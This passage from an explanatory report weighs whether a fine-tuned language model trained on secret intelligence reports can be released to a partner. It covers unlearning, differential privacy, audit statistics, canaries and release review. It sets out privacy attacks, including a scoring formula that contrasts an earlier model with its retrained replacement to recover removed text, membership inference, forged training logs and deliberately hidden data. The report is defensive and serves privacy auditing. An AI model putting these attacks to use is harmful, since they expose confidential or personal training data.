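where each Δ is one adapter's correction to the weights. To remove a shard, it averages the other 19, which takes minutes. Twenty adapters with 20 million parameters each need only 800 megabytes. Averaging also shrinks each adapter's contribution to a twentieth, which may weaken whatever it learned. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, count merging over separate shards as exact unlearning, but note that exact methods need significantly more computation and storage than approximate ones. The removal is exact only if the agency didn't tune the mixture on the reports it later removes.

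For a single release, the agency hardly needs any of this, because it can repeat its fine-tuning in only a few hours on one chip. SISA is better suited to a hospital that has to process patients' deletion requests month after month.

### When the earlier model is already out

Suppose the agency gave the partner its first fine-tuned model, then discovered that a report in the training data contained secret A and sent a replacement retrained without that report. The replacement retains nothing from the report, but the partner now has two models that differ mainly because only the first was trained on it.

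Wu and colleagues, whose paper also appears under the title *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, show how to use that difference. Their attack scores each possible next token by

log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities from the earlier and the retrained model, and w is greater than 1. Suppose the earlier model gives the right town a probability of 10% and the capital 30%, so that it usually names the capital. The retrained model gives the town 0.1% and the capital still 30%. If w is 2, the score q is proportional to p_before² / p_after, which is 10 for the town and 0.3 for the capital. The comparison picks the right town even though neither model would have named it first. To avoid nonsense, the attack ignores tokens that the earlier model considers extremely unlikely.

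The researchers fine-tuned two models on BBC news articles, retrained them without a tenth of the data, and gave the attack the first half of removed passages. The table shows how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Model | Retrained model alone | Earlier model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

The first title, *Breaking the Gold Standard*, overstates the result. The retrained models revealed almost nothing by themselves, as expected when retraining from a clean checkpoint. In the test on invented patient records, the retrained model alone reproduced none of the removed records. For Llama-2, most of the leak came from the earlier model alone. But sending a replacement clearly increased the leak. The replacement helped the attack least when the earlier model had trained for many passes and already reproduced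 much of the text.

Adding unrelated text to the retraining as a defence lowered the success rate only slightly, even when there was ten times as much of it as the text that had been removed. Adding enough random noise to each training step lowered the rate to roughly that of the earlier model alone, but the retrained model was then hardly better than one without the fine-tuning.

An attacker with query access and saved probabilities from the earlier model could compare them with the new model's without having both files. Two partners with different versions could also pool them. Anyone who receives the agency's fine-tuned model already has two versions to compare, because the public original is in effect the version retrained without any of the reports.

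The agency should therefore finish its review before the first release. If a model containing A has already gone to the partner, the agency should treat A as exposed and, if it can, move the safe house. A replacement model still keeps A from people who never had the first version, as long as they can't get that version from someone who did.

### Showing where a file came from

A reviewer who accepts the argument still has to check that the file on the agency's disk is the one from the clean run. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from every bit of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A matching hash shows that the base model is identical to the developer's public release. For a newly trained file, it shows only that the file has not changed since the agency recorded the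 hash.

A log can connect the files. Each entry lists the hashes of the checkpoint, data and code that went into a training run and of the weights that came out, and the person or machine responsible signs it. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain. Such a log would suit Directive 505's requirement to track each AI's origins. But a valid chain doesn't prove that the entries were true or complete when they were signed, because an engineer could have left out a dataset.

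Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the engineer. A secure processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement with a key that its manufacturer built in. If the software hashes every file it reads, the statement can tie the new weights to those files. The statement is good evidence of what ran, but it doesn't show that the files were free of sensitive material. It also depends on the processor keeping its key secret. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, which an agency that owns the machine could also do.

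Researchers have also tried to use records of the training process to prove what data a model was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how one scheme, proof-of-learning, could show that a developer used no data beyond what it recorded. The developer hands over a series of encrypted checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats some of the stretches between checkpoints and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the developer's. Checking every stretch means repeating the whole training, and commercial developers may not want to reveal their checkpoints. Dishonest developers can also try to construct a false record that passes, much like the forged logs that Thudi and colleagues described.

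Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made such deception harder. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, so it cannot arrange the data to suit a false account. The verifier also uses the fact that a model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well. If the developer claims that a passage was in the last stretch of training before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the passage better than expected. In their experiments, these checks caught every proof-of-learning attack then known.

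The agency has the harder task of proving a negative. A reviewer could look for the same temporary improvement on the 50,000 reports, and finding one would be a strong warning. But this test might miss a paraphrase that an engineer had added, or only the name of the town. Two untampered runs can also differ slightly because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and one report's effect might fall within that tolerance. Later research on unlearning has found forged logs easier to detect than researchers first feared, but if somebody doctored only one of 60 stretches, a verifier who checks ten has a one in six chance of checking that one.

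With a training run this small, the reviewer can do better by repeating all of it. If the new model uses only public documents, the reviewer can download the original model, take the documents and code across the boundary after people have read them, and train on a computer that has never held the reports. The reviewer can then release that copy without matching it to the agency's file. The only remaining worry is what somebody might have carried over from the reports in the documents, code and settings. A model that trains on the remaining 49,699 reports has to stay inside until training is over, so the reviewer can't retrain it this way and depends on the log instead.

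### What regulators have accepted as proof of deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever, required it to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The words "in part" should also cover a later model that started from an affected one. Everalbum had 90 days to delete these models and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also let the FTC demand records and interview staff.

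Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in 2021. In its compliance report, the company addresses deletion in one sentence, saying that it had submitted the written statements on time. Elsewhere in the report, it says that none of the technology it sells was trained on the app's data, and lists its sources as public datasets, consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who must obtain consent. Like the agency, the company argues from lineage, but readers have only its word, with no hashes, logs or tests to check.

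A case from 2026 had even less formal proof. The dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai 3 million users' photos in 2014 to train facial-recognition models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that OkCupid's March settlement with the FTC didn't require anyone to delete data, whereas such orders had been common under the previous chair. Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, but it gave its assurance about the models to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). A model can have many descendants in twelve years, and an assurance about models "trained on the data" may not cover those that only inherited weights or learned from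 outputs.

Sworn statements are still useful because they make somebody answerable, and a company that lies risks prosecution. That may be enough for a consumer regulator, which can return to court if a deleted model turns up again. An agency can't make a partner forget a secret, so it should ask for a signed statement from whoever ran the training and also repeat the training wherever it can.

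## Differential privacy: limiting retention during training

An agency that retrains without the reports loses whatever the model could have learned from them. As a compromise, the agency can use differential privacy, which means training on the reports but clipping each one's influence and adding noise so that no single report can change the resulting model by more than a fixed amount.

The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

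P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The formula for approximate unlearning has the same form. Researchers call ε the privacy loss or privacy budget. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, adding a report can make any given result at most e², or 7.4, times as likely.

The allowance δ permits rare outcomes that break this limit completely. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that a program could publish one person's record in full and still meet the definition if δ is greater than one divided by the number of people. A common choice for δ is 10⁻⁵, which with 50,000 reports would allow a program with an even chance of publishing one of them. The usual training algorithm doesn't fail in this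 way, but the agency should still insist on a much smaller δ.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

Most private training uses a modified form of the ordinary training step, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out for neural networks:

1. Choose a batch at random, giving each report the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each report in the batch, and clip it by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). No gradient is then longer than C.
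3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
4. Use this noisy average to update the weights as usual.
5. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Suppose C and σ are both 1. The only report to mention a safe house is unusual, so it might have a gradient of length 8. Clipping shrinks this to 1, about the size of the noise in any one direction, so nobody can easily tell whether the report was in the batch. But if 2,000 reports all push the weights the same way, their clipped gradients can add up to 2,000 in that direction. The noise is tiny by comparison, so the model can still learn what many reports have in common.

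The simplest accounting method adds the losses, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and adding their losses would greatly overstate the total. The 2016 paper introduced a more exact method, the moments accountant. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) reports that this method could prove values of ε below 10 for the same algorithm.

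Once training ends, no computation on the model can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the reports. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. The partner can query the model without limit, compress it, train it further or subtract the public original, and the same ε still applies. But if the agency releases two models trained on the same reports, their privacy losses add up.

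### The limit on attackers

Suppose an attacker has a test for whether the agency trained its model on a certain report. If S is the set of all models for which the test gives a yes, the two probabilities in the definition are the test's true-positive and false-positive rates, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most about 0.74%. At the same false-positive rate, the best attack on a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 found 98.1% of its training texts. If the ministry tested its archive against a model trained at ε = 2, it could expect to flag at most about 7 of the 1,000 stolen memos, along with 99 others.

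The guarantee also limits how well a partner can guess secret A. Someone who knows nothing about the safe house has a 0.1% chance of picking the right town. Access to the weights could raise that chance to at most 0.74%, however good the attack.

A partner who has already narrowed the search to four towns might gain much more. If the model were trained without the report, this partner would guess wrong 75% of the time. The definition also holds with its two sides swapped, so training on the report can cut that figure to no less than 75% × e⁻², or about 10%. The guarantee therefore allows the partner to be right up to about 90% of the time. A real attack would probably succeed less often, but the agency couldn't use ε = 2 to rule out a 90% success rate.

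### Why secret B is not covered

These limits apply to a single record. Removing k records takes k steps, each of which can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so the privacy loss for the group can reach kε. δ also grows, and faster than ε. The table shows how quickly a guarantee of ε = 2 per report weakens when several reports contain the same secret.

| Reports containing the secret | Privacy loss for the group | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
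|---|---|---|
| 1 (secret A) | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No useful limit |
| 300 (secret B) | 600 | No useful limit |

The differential privacy guarantee is useless by the fourth report. It has the same problem with the stolen memos, because it hides whether the agency has any particular memo but not whether it has a thousand of them.

This follows from the purpose of differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006 to protect individuals while still revealing patterns in the data. Near and Darais give the example of differentially private statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes, which reveals something about every Joe, including those who aren't in the data. In the agency's reports, the fact that heavy rain blinds a foreign radar is such a pattern, and it is also secret.

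A model may fail to learn B even without a useful guarantee for it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. At ε = 30, the model learned facts that appeared 60 times per pass, but at ε = 13 or below it did not. Each of those facts appeared 900 times in total, as often as secret B does in three passes through the agency's reports. The result is mildly encouraging, but GPT-2 is far smaller than the agency's model, and there were only five facts at each frequency. The researchers also measured only the probability the model gave the right answer, which is a weaker test than an attack on the weights.

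### Protecting a group of records

The agency could change what counts as one record. A hospital offers a simpler example. If the protected unit is a single note and ε is 2, a patient with 20 notes has a privacy loss of up to 40. If the unit is the patient, the loss is at most 2, however many notes there are. Near and Darais consider the unit more important in many ways than ε, and recommend protecting everything from one person by default. One way to do this is to cap the number of records kept per person and add noise in proportion to the cap.

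To cover secret B, the agency could treat all 300 radar reports as one record and clip their combined gradient. But it would have to do the same for its other secrets. If each subject had about 300 reports, the collection would shrink from 50,000 records to 167, and noise large enough to hide one record would obscure much of what the others have in common. Some reports would also belong to several groups.

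In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) deal with overlapping groups by limiting how often each secret appears in the training data. They treated 100,000 uncommon words in research abstracts as secrets. Most of these words appeared in 50 to 100 abstracts. Their software kept as many abstracts for training as it could without using any secret too often. This cut the noise they needed about eightfold, and the model's loss on new text fell by about 7.5% despite the smaller training set.

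Ganesh and colleagues also set a less demanding goal than differential privacy. An owner may not mind if people know that a secret exists, as long as they can't reconstruct it. This works well for a long piece of confidential code, which nobody could guess, but less well for the name of a town that a partner could guess from a short list. The method also needs a list of the secrets and the records that contain them, and Ganesh and colleagues say compiling it may be the hardest part. The agency couldn't list a secret that no analyst had noticed, such as the date of the unit's move.

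### Removing duplicates and redacting

Removing duplicates before training makes the guarantee more useful. If staff forwarded the report containing secret A to four other offices and all five copies entered the training data, the loss for A would be 10 instead of 2. Removing the extra copies brings it back to 2. The software should also look for near-copies, such as a later report that quotes the paragraph about the safe house. Removing duplicates won't help with secret B, because 300 reports by different analysts aren't copies of each other.

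The agency can also redact a secret before training, for example by replacing the town's name with a placeholder. If every mention and every clue is removed, the model can't learn the town from the reports, which is better protection than any value of ε provides. But if only the name is replaced, a reader may still recognise the town from the border crossing and the airport. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) trains a medical chatbot on conversations from which software had removed identifying details. It still treats the conversations as sensitive, because identifiers can slip through and a rare combination of symptoms can point to one patient.

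Redaction therefore works for secrets that the agency knows about, even those in hundreds of reports, while private training protects details that nobody thought to redact, provided they appear in only one or two reports. To remove B by redaction, the agency would have to find every statement that links the radar with rain, including a passing remark that pilots preferred wet nights.

### What private training costs

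When it came out in 2025, Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorisation, but every earlier Gemma model showed some.

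The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies separately to each copy of a document. The training data could include up to seven copies of the same document, so the total privacy loss for that document could reach 14. The software also split some documents between sequences. Most of the agency's reports are short enough to fit in one sequence, so the agency could avoid splitting them by making each report its own sequence.

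VaultGemma is much less capable than ordinary models of its size. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. Its developers say it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. They chose their settings using research on the trade-offs between computing power, privacy and usefulness, which builds on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Each training step used about 518,000 sequences on average, ten times the number of reports the agency has.

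Fine-tuning needs less data because the model has already been trained on the language. The closest guide for the agency is *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), in which Dufour and Duncan trained models on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries to assign diagnostic codes. They scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing codes. An ordinary, non-private adapter scored 0.521. Direct private training scored 0.258 at ε = 2. The best private method, which distilled two larger private models into a small one, scored 0.330 at ε = 6.

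Their membership test had an AUC of 0.565 against the ordinary adapter and between 0.485 and 0.512 against the private models, which looks like a small benefit given that privacy halved the models' score. However, the test was simple and too weak to show how much protection the stronger guarantee added. Its results didn't change consistently as ε rose from 2 to 6, although the highest true-positive rate the guarantee allows at a 0.1% false-positive rate rises from 0.74% to 40%.

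Models trained with differential privacy may also make more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than the model, and had it write articles on the same topics. Without privacy, 37.7% of its claims about AI topics were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no measurable improvement on these topics. The model made false claims where it lacked knowledge instead of leaving those details out, which would be a serious fault if a partner relied on it for intelligence.

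Newer methods reduce the loss of usefulness somewhat, but their gains are modest compared with the losses in the medical study. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the clipping and noise during training and report an average gain in usefulness of 5.6% on models with up to 7 billion parameters. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports consistent improvements from choosing which parts of the model to train.

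### Judging a claim of differential privacy

NIST published the final version of its guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organisations judge claims like these. According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations use values up to 20, but the higher values don't always protect people in practice. For text, according to the draft, it is often unclear whose data a passage is, which makes a meaningful unit of privacy difficult or even impossible to define. NIST scientist Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, said there was "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

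A reviewer should also ask which stages of training the guarantee covers. Bhujel trained his chatbot privately at all three stages that used patients' conversations, including the one in which it learned from ranked answers, and added up the privacy losses. If the agency used private training for its reports but not for its analysts' corrections, a secret in a correction would have no protection. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect anything the starting model had already memorised. This would matter if the agency began with a model it had already trained on other secrets, but not if the starting model was public.

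Private training has a great advantage over testing because the limit set by ε holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented, while an extraction attack that fails today may succeed next year with improvements. Near and Darais call differential privacy the best known method for protecting against "known and future attacks". But if ε is very large, the limit allows almost anything. Ganesh and colleagues found that even a little noise sharply reduced memorised text with almost no downside, but an agency that adds so little noise has to rely on testing again.

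The agency also has to choose private training before it starts fine-tuning. If it has already fine-tuned its model in the ordinary way, it must go back to the original model and train again.

The guarantee holds only if the code is correct, and mistakes are easy to miss. Engineers often clip gradients to keep ordinary training stable, but usually after averaging them across the batch. Clipping the average doesn't limit any single report's influence, yet the training runs normally and the model looks fine. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise can vanish when added to a very large number. Near and Darais therefore recommend well-tested libraries over custom code. A canary audit can expose some mistakes, but passing one doesn't prove that the code is correct.

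The noise must also stay secret. A reviewer needs the random seed that generated the noise to repeat the training exactly, but a partner with the same seed could recreate the noise and subtract it. The agency should therefore keep the seed, and any log that contains it, on its own side of the boundary.

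## What a failed attack does and does not prove

If the agency trained its model without differential privacy, it has no guaranteed limit on what an attacker could learn and has to rely on tests. Suppose its testers try extraction attacks and membership inference, and neither turns up anything. The argument for release then goes:

1. The tests found nothing.
2. If the model had retained the information, the tests would probably have found it.
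3. The partner can do no better than the testers.
4. Therefore it is safe to give the partner the model.

Even the first premise depends on what the testers recorded. If fine-tuning raised the right town's probability but another town still ranked first, a tester who read only the model's answers would report finding nothing, while one who compared its probabilities with the original model's would report a leak.

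### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

The second premise concerns the test's power, the chance that it finds retained information when it is there. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model retained the secret, and w the power. If the test never gives a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(retained, given that the test found nothing) = π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)]

Suppose π is 50%, so that 50 out of 100 such models would have retained the secret. A test with 90% power misses five of them and finds nothing in the 50 models that didn't retain it. Five of the 55 models with clean results, or about 9%, still hold the secret. A test with 30% power misses 35, so 35 of the 85 models with clean results, or about 41%, still hold it.

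| Chance of retention before the test | After a clean result, 90% power | After a clean result, 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |

The bottom row is the closest match to secret B, which appeared 900 times in training over three passes through the reports. If a test finds no trace of B, the most likely explanation is that the test failed to detect it.

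A second test helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. If two independent tests with 90% power both find nothing, a 50% chance that the model retains the secret falls to about 1%. But if both tests use the same phrases, and the model responds only to others, the second adds almost nothing. Small remaining risks also add up. Suppose the agency tests for 100 secrets, each with a 50% chance of being retained, using one independent test with 90% power for each. If it finds none, it should still expect the model to hold about nine.

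### Zero hits in 3,000 tries

Suppose the testers send the model 3,000 independent prompts and none reveals a secret. They can estimate an upper limit on the leak rate with the rule of three, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts the limit is about 0.1%, because a model that leaked at that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing the test without a leak.

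A leak rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 leaks in a million queries, and a partner who holds the weights can run that many. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need 3 million prompts without a leak. How much this matters depends on the secret. If a leak reveals a paragraph from a report, the partner may need only one. But if every prompt asks for the location of the safe house, a model that answers correctly 0.1% of the time is no better than guessing.

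The limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety staff can also apply the rule to subgroups of patients. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts concerned the radar, the limit for radar questions is about 10%. The true leak rate may be lower, but 30 prompts can't rule out a rate that high. Similarly, 3,000 slight rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than ten prompts.

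An average rate can also hide a prompt that works every time. If one in 10,000 possible prompts always reveals the secret, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 74% chance of missing all of them. A partner who finds such a prompt can use it repeatedly.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk by measuring the probability that each prompt will draw out a forbidden answer, even if it didn't in the test. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of that highest probability by roughly the same fraction.

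Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of drawing out the secret, and the most effective of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the most effective of 10,000 will work about one time in 460, and the most effective of 100,000 about one time in 60. Yet testers who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no leaks.

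Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as the tested ones, so it would probably underestimate the risk from a partner who uses each answer to improve the next question.

### Measuring a test's power with planted secrets

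The agency can't measure the test's power on its real secrets, because it doesn't know which of them the model retained. Canaries help only partly, because the testers know which canaries they planted but not which ones the model retained. Suppose they plant 40 and find 12. The model may have retained all 40, in which case the test has 30% power, or it may have retained only 12, in which case the test found everything. If the same test misses a real secret that behaves like the canaries, the model retained that secret in the first case but not in the second.

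To tell these apart, the agency needs canaries that it knows the model retained. It could train a separate copy until the copy gives every canary in answer to one fixed question, then have testers who don't know that question try to find the canaries. If they find all 40, the power is at least about 93%, with 95% confidence. However, the extra training may make these canaries easier to find than secret A is in the model the agency wants to release.

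Using canaries that are too easy to find is a dangerous error because it makes the test look more powerful than it is. Heavily repeated canaries can make the problem worse, since they make a model retain the other canaries more strongly.

The surrounding text also affects how much a model memorises. When Schwarzschild and colleagues disguised a canary's code in the training input, for example as binary digits, models generally memorised it more than when it was visible and less than when it was hidden. A real report could fall anywhere in this range, since a border crossing and an airport partly reveal the town. They also caution that a model may not memorise abstract facts about a person as it does random codes, and conclude that low extraction risk under one protocol is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

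Different attacks also need different canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* used a language model to write canaries, with settings that made the text more or less strange. Membership inference worked best on very strange canaries, while text reconstruction worked best on more ordinary ones. Some of these canaries leaked from models trained with differential privacy, even though every older type of canary had shown no significant leak. An agency that used only the older types would have called the same models clean. The paper describes a clean audit as a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for considering a model private.

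### Secrets the testers cannot ask about

A tester has to know or suspect that heavy rain blinds the radar to ask the model whether it does. A good list of test questions therefore collects the most sensitive points from 50,000 reports in a few pages, and may need a higher classification than most of the reports. Everyone who writes the questions or reads the answers needs the right clearance, and the test has to happen inside the security boundary. An outside reviewer may be told only that 1,200 questions produced no leaks, and so can't judge whether the questions were good. The agency can at least show the reviewer its canaries, because it invented them.

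Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing since April of that year whether Anthropic's Claude would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. According to Anthropic, the agency's staff tested its models in a secure environment for a year before the two began developing safeguards together. Such an arrangement lets people who know the secrets ask the model about them without first sending the questions to the developer, but the developer then has to take some of the results on trust.

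Finding nothing is more convincing when the search covered nearly everything. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which no residents report a burglary, which is stronger evidence if 99% of them replied than if 10% did. The agency can get this kind of coverage by running a membership test on all 50,000 reports or ranking all 1,000 towns.

The agency can't list every secret that someone could infer by combining reports. The date of the unit's move follows from three reports, and 50,000 reports contain about 21 trillion possible sets of three. Nearly all of these sets reveal nothing, but nobody can check them all to find the few that do. A clean result therefore covers only the secrets on the agency's list, and the agency can't measure its test's power on the rest.

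### When a later attack finds more

The third premise, that the partner can do no better than the testers, has proved false in documented cases. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods of protecting image classifiers from membership inference, four of them designed for privacy. They found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

One defense, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the possible answers in the same order. LiRA, an attack that depends on those scores, found only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues then ignored the scores and recorded which of 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each picture the model classified correctly. This found almost three times as many members, so part of HAMP's apparent protection came from disrupting LiRA in particular.

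Another method, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to copy their answers, using for each picture only the models that never trained on it. SELENA's developers proved that these models' combined answer about a picture reveals nothing about whether that picture was in the training data. But a model that never trained on the picture may have trained on a near-copy, and can pass on what it learned from that. When Aerni and colleagues planted wrongly labelled pictures with duplicates, they detected 52.7% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 13.8% for wrongly labelled pictures without duplicates. The developers had thought such near-copies unlikely, but the standard photograph collection used in these tests contains some, and most collections of intelligence reports would too.

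These results come from a single collection of small photographs, so the figures don't carry over to language models. But testing a defence only against attacks that weren't designed for it is a more general mistake, and it is still common. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes it in research on model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data from a model. Researchers often test new defences using an attack's published settings, even when the defence changes the gradients that the attack follows. If the attack fails, the data may be just as exposed to somebody who adjusts the settings.

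The agency's testers should therefore know exactly how engineers trained and protected the model, and design attacks to get around those protections. If the partner will receive the weights, the testers should also try retraining the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends this for open-weight models because users might deliberately retrain them to do harm.

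### Released weights cannot be recalled

Even if the testers use the best attacks available, the third premise may hold only on the day of release. Nobody can recall released weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so the partner can try every attack that researchers publish later. If the agency instead grants only query access, it can try new attacks itself and cut off access when one succeeds.

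An attack that fails today may be followed by one that works, and how much that matters depends on how long the secret must be kept. The date of a unit's move is worth little once the unit has moved, so an attack invented after that does little harm. An informant's name may need protection for the rest of that person's life. The agency should therefore establish how long each secret has to last, and be much more sceptical of a clean result for those that must last decades.

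A model that withstands an attack can also become vulnerable when a later version is released, because an attacker can compare the two. Wu and colleagues showed this with a model and its retrained replacement. Such comparisons can even expose records that remained in the training data. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), an attack that used the models from before and after unlearning performed up to 12% better than an older attack on records that nobody had asked to remove.

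A new version of a model can leak more than the old one, even when nobody compares the two. In an experiment in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers extracted email addresses from a model, removed them from the training data, and trained again. The same prompts then extracted other addresses, which the first model had been close to memorising. They also trained five new models to check that random differences between training runs didn't explain the effect. If the agency removes the report containing secret A and retrains, it therefore has to repeat its tests for every other secret.

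*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a guarantee that a whole sequence of releases reveals little about any individual. Whether or not the agency can get such a guarantee, its testers should attack each new model together with every version the partner already has.

### The assumption of honest training

The argument also has the unstated premise that whoever trained the model wasn't using it to smuggle data out. *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta, 2019), a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, warns that somebody can deliberately hide training data in a model.

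Canaries measure how well a test finds what a model memorised in ordinary training. They can't show how well it would find information that a dishonest engineer hid on purpose, because the engineer would choose a hiding place that the test doesn't search. The agency therefore needs a separate reason to trust the training, such as control over the code and the people who run it, or a second team that repeats the training independently.

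### Is zero risk the right standard?

Someone who wants to release the model can reply that nobody demands zero risk from other releases. Agencies publish analysts' unclassified articles even though an article may contain a clue that every reviewer missed. Drug regulators don't require proof that a medicine never causes a particular harm either. When a side effect doesn't appear in trials, they expect the manufacturer to use the rule of three to work out how common it could still be.

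This is a fair reply to anyone who would refuse every release until a test proves that nothing remains, since no test can prove that. But it also commits the agency to estimating the risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A statement that the agency's testers "found nothing" gives no such information.

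The comparison with drugs also has limits. An attacker looks for the prompts most likely to work, whereas nobody seeks out the patients most likely to suffer a side effect, so a leak rate measured on ordinary prompts may be far too low. An agency also can't withdraw weights the way a regulator can withdraw a drug to protect everyone who hasn't yet taken it.

The reply is strongest when the agency has measured its test's power, the partner has no better access than the testers had, and a mistake would do limited harm. Query access for another government office could meet these conditions if the agency monitors the queries and the secrets will soon be out of date.

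The reply is weak when an uncleared partner will receive the full weights of a model that may hold secret A. The agency has little reason to accept a 9% chance that the partner could find the safe house, because it can retrain the model without that report in a few hours. The risk might be acceptable if the release would save lives and the agency had no alternative.

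## How a release review is carried out

Someone has to decide, based on the test results, whether to release the model, and sign the decision. The best-documented method comes from the UK's trusted research environments, whose staff already check every table and graph that leaves. They use a framework called the Five Safes to assess separately whether the project, people, data, setting and outputs are safe. A model leaves as an output, but the other four affect what it can reveal. For example, if staff replace patients' names with codes before training, the model isn't trained on the names.

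Models were a new problem for these staff. The GRAIMATTER project, a British team of computer scientists, lawyers and statisticians, reported that none of the 20 environments covered by an earlier set of interviews had a mature process for checking models. The team published its proposals in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022).

### Before, during and after a project

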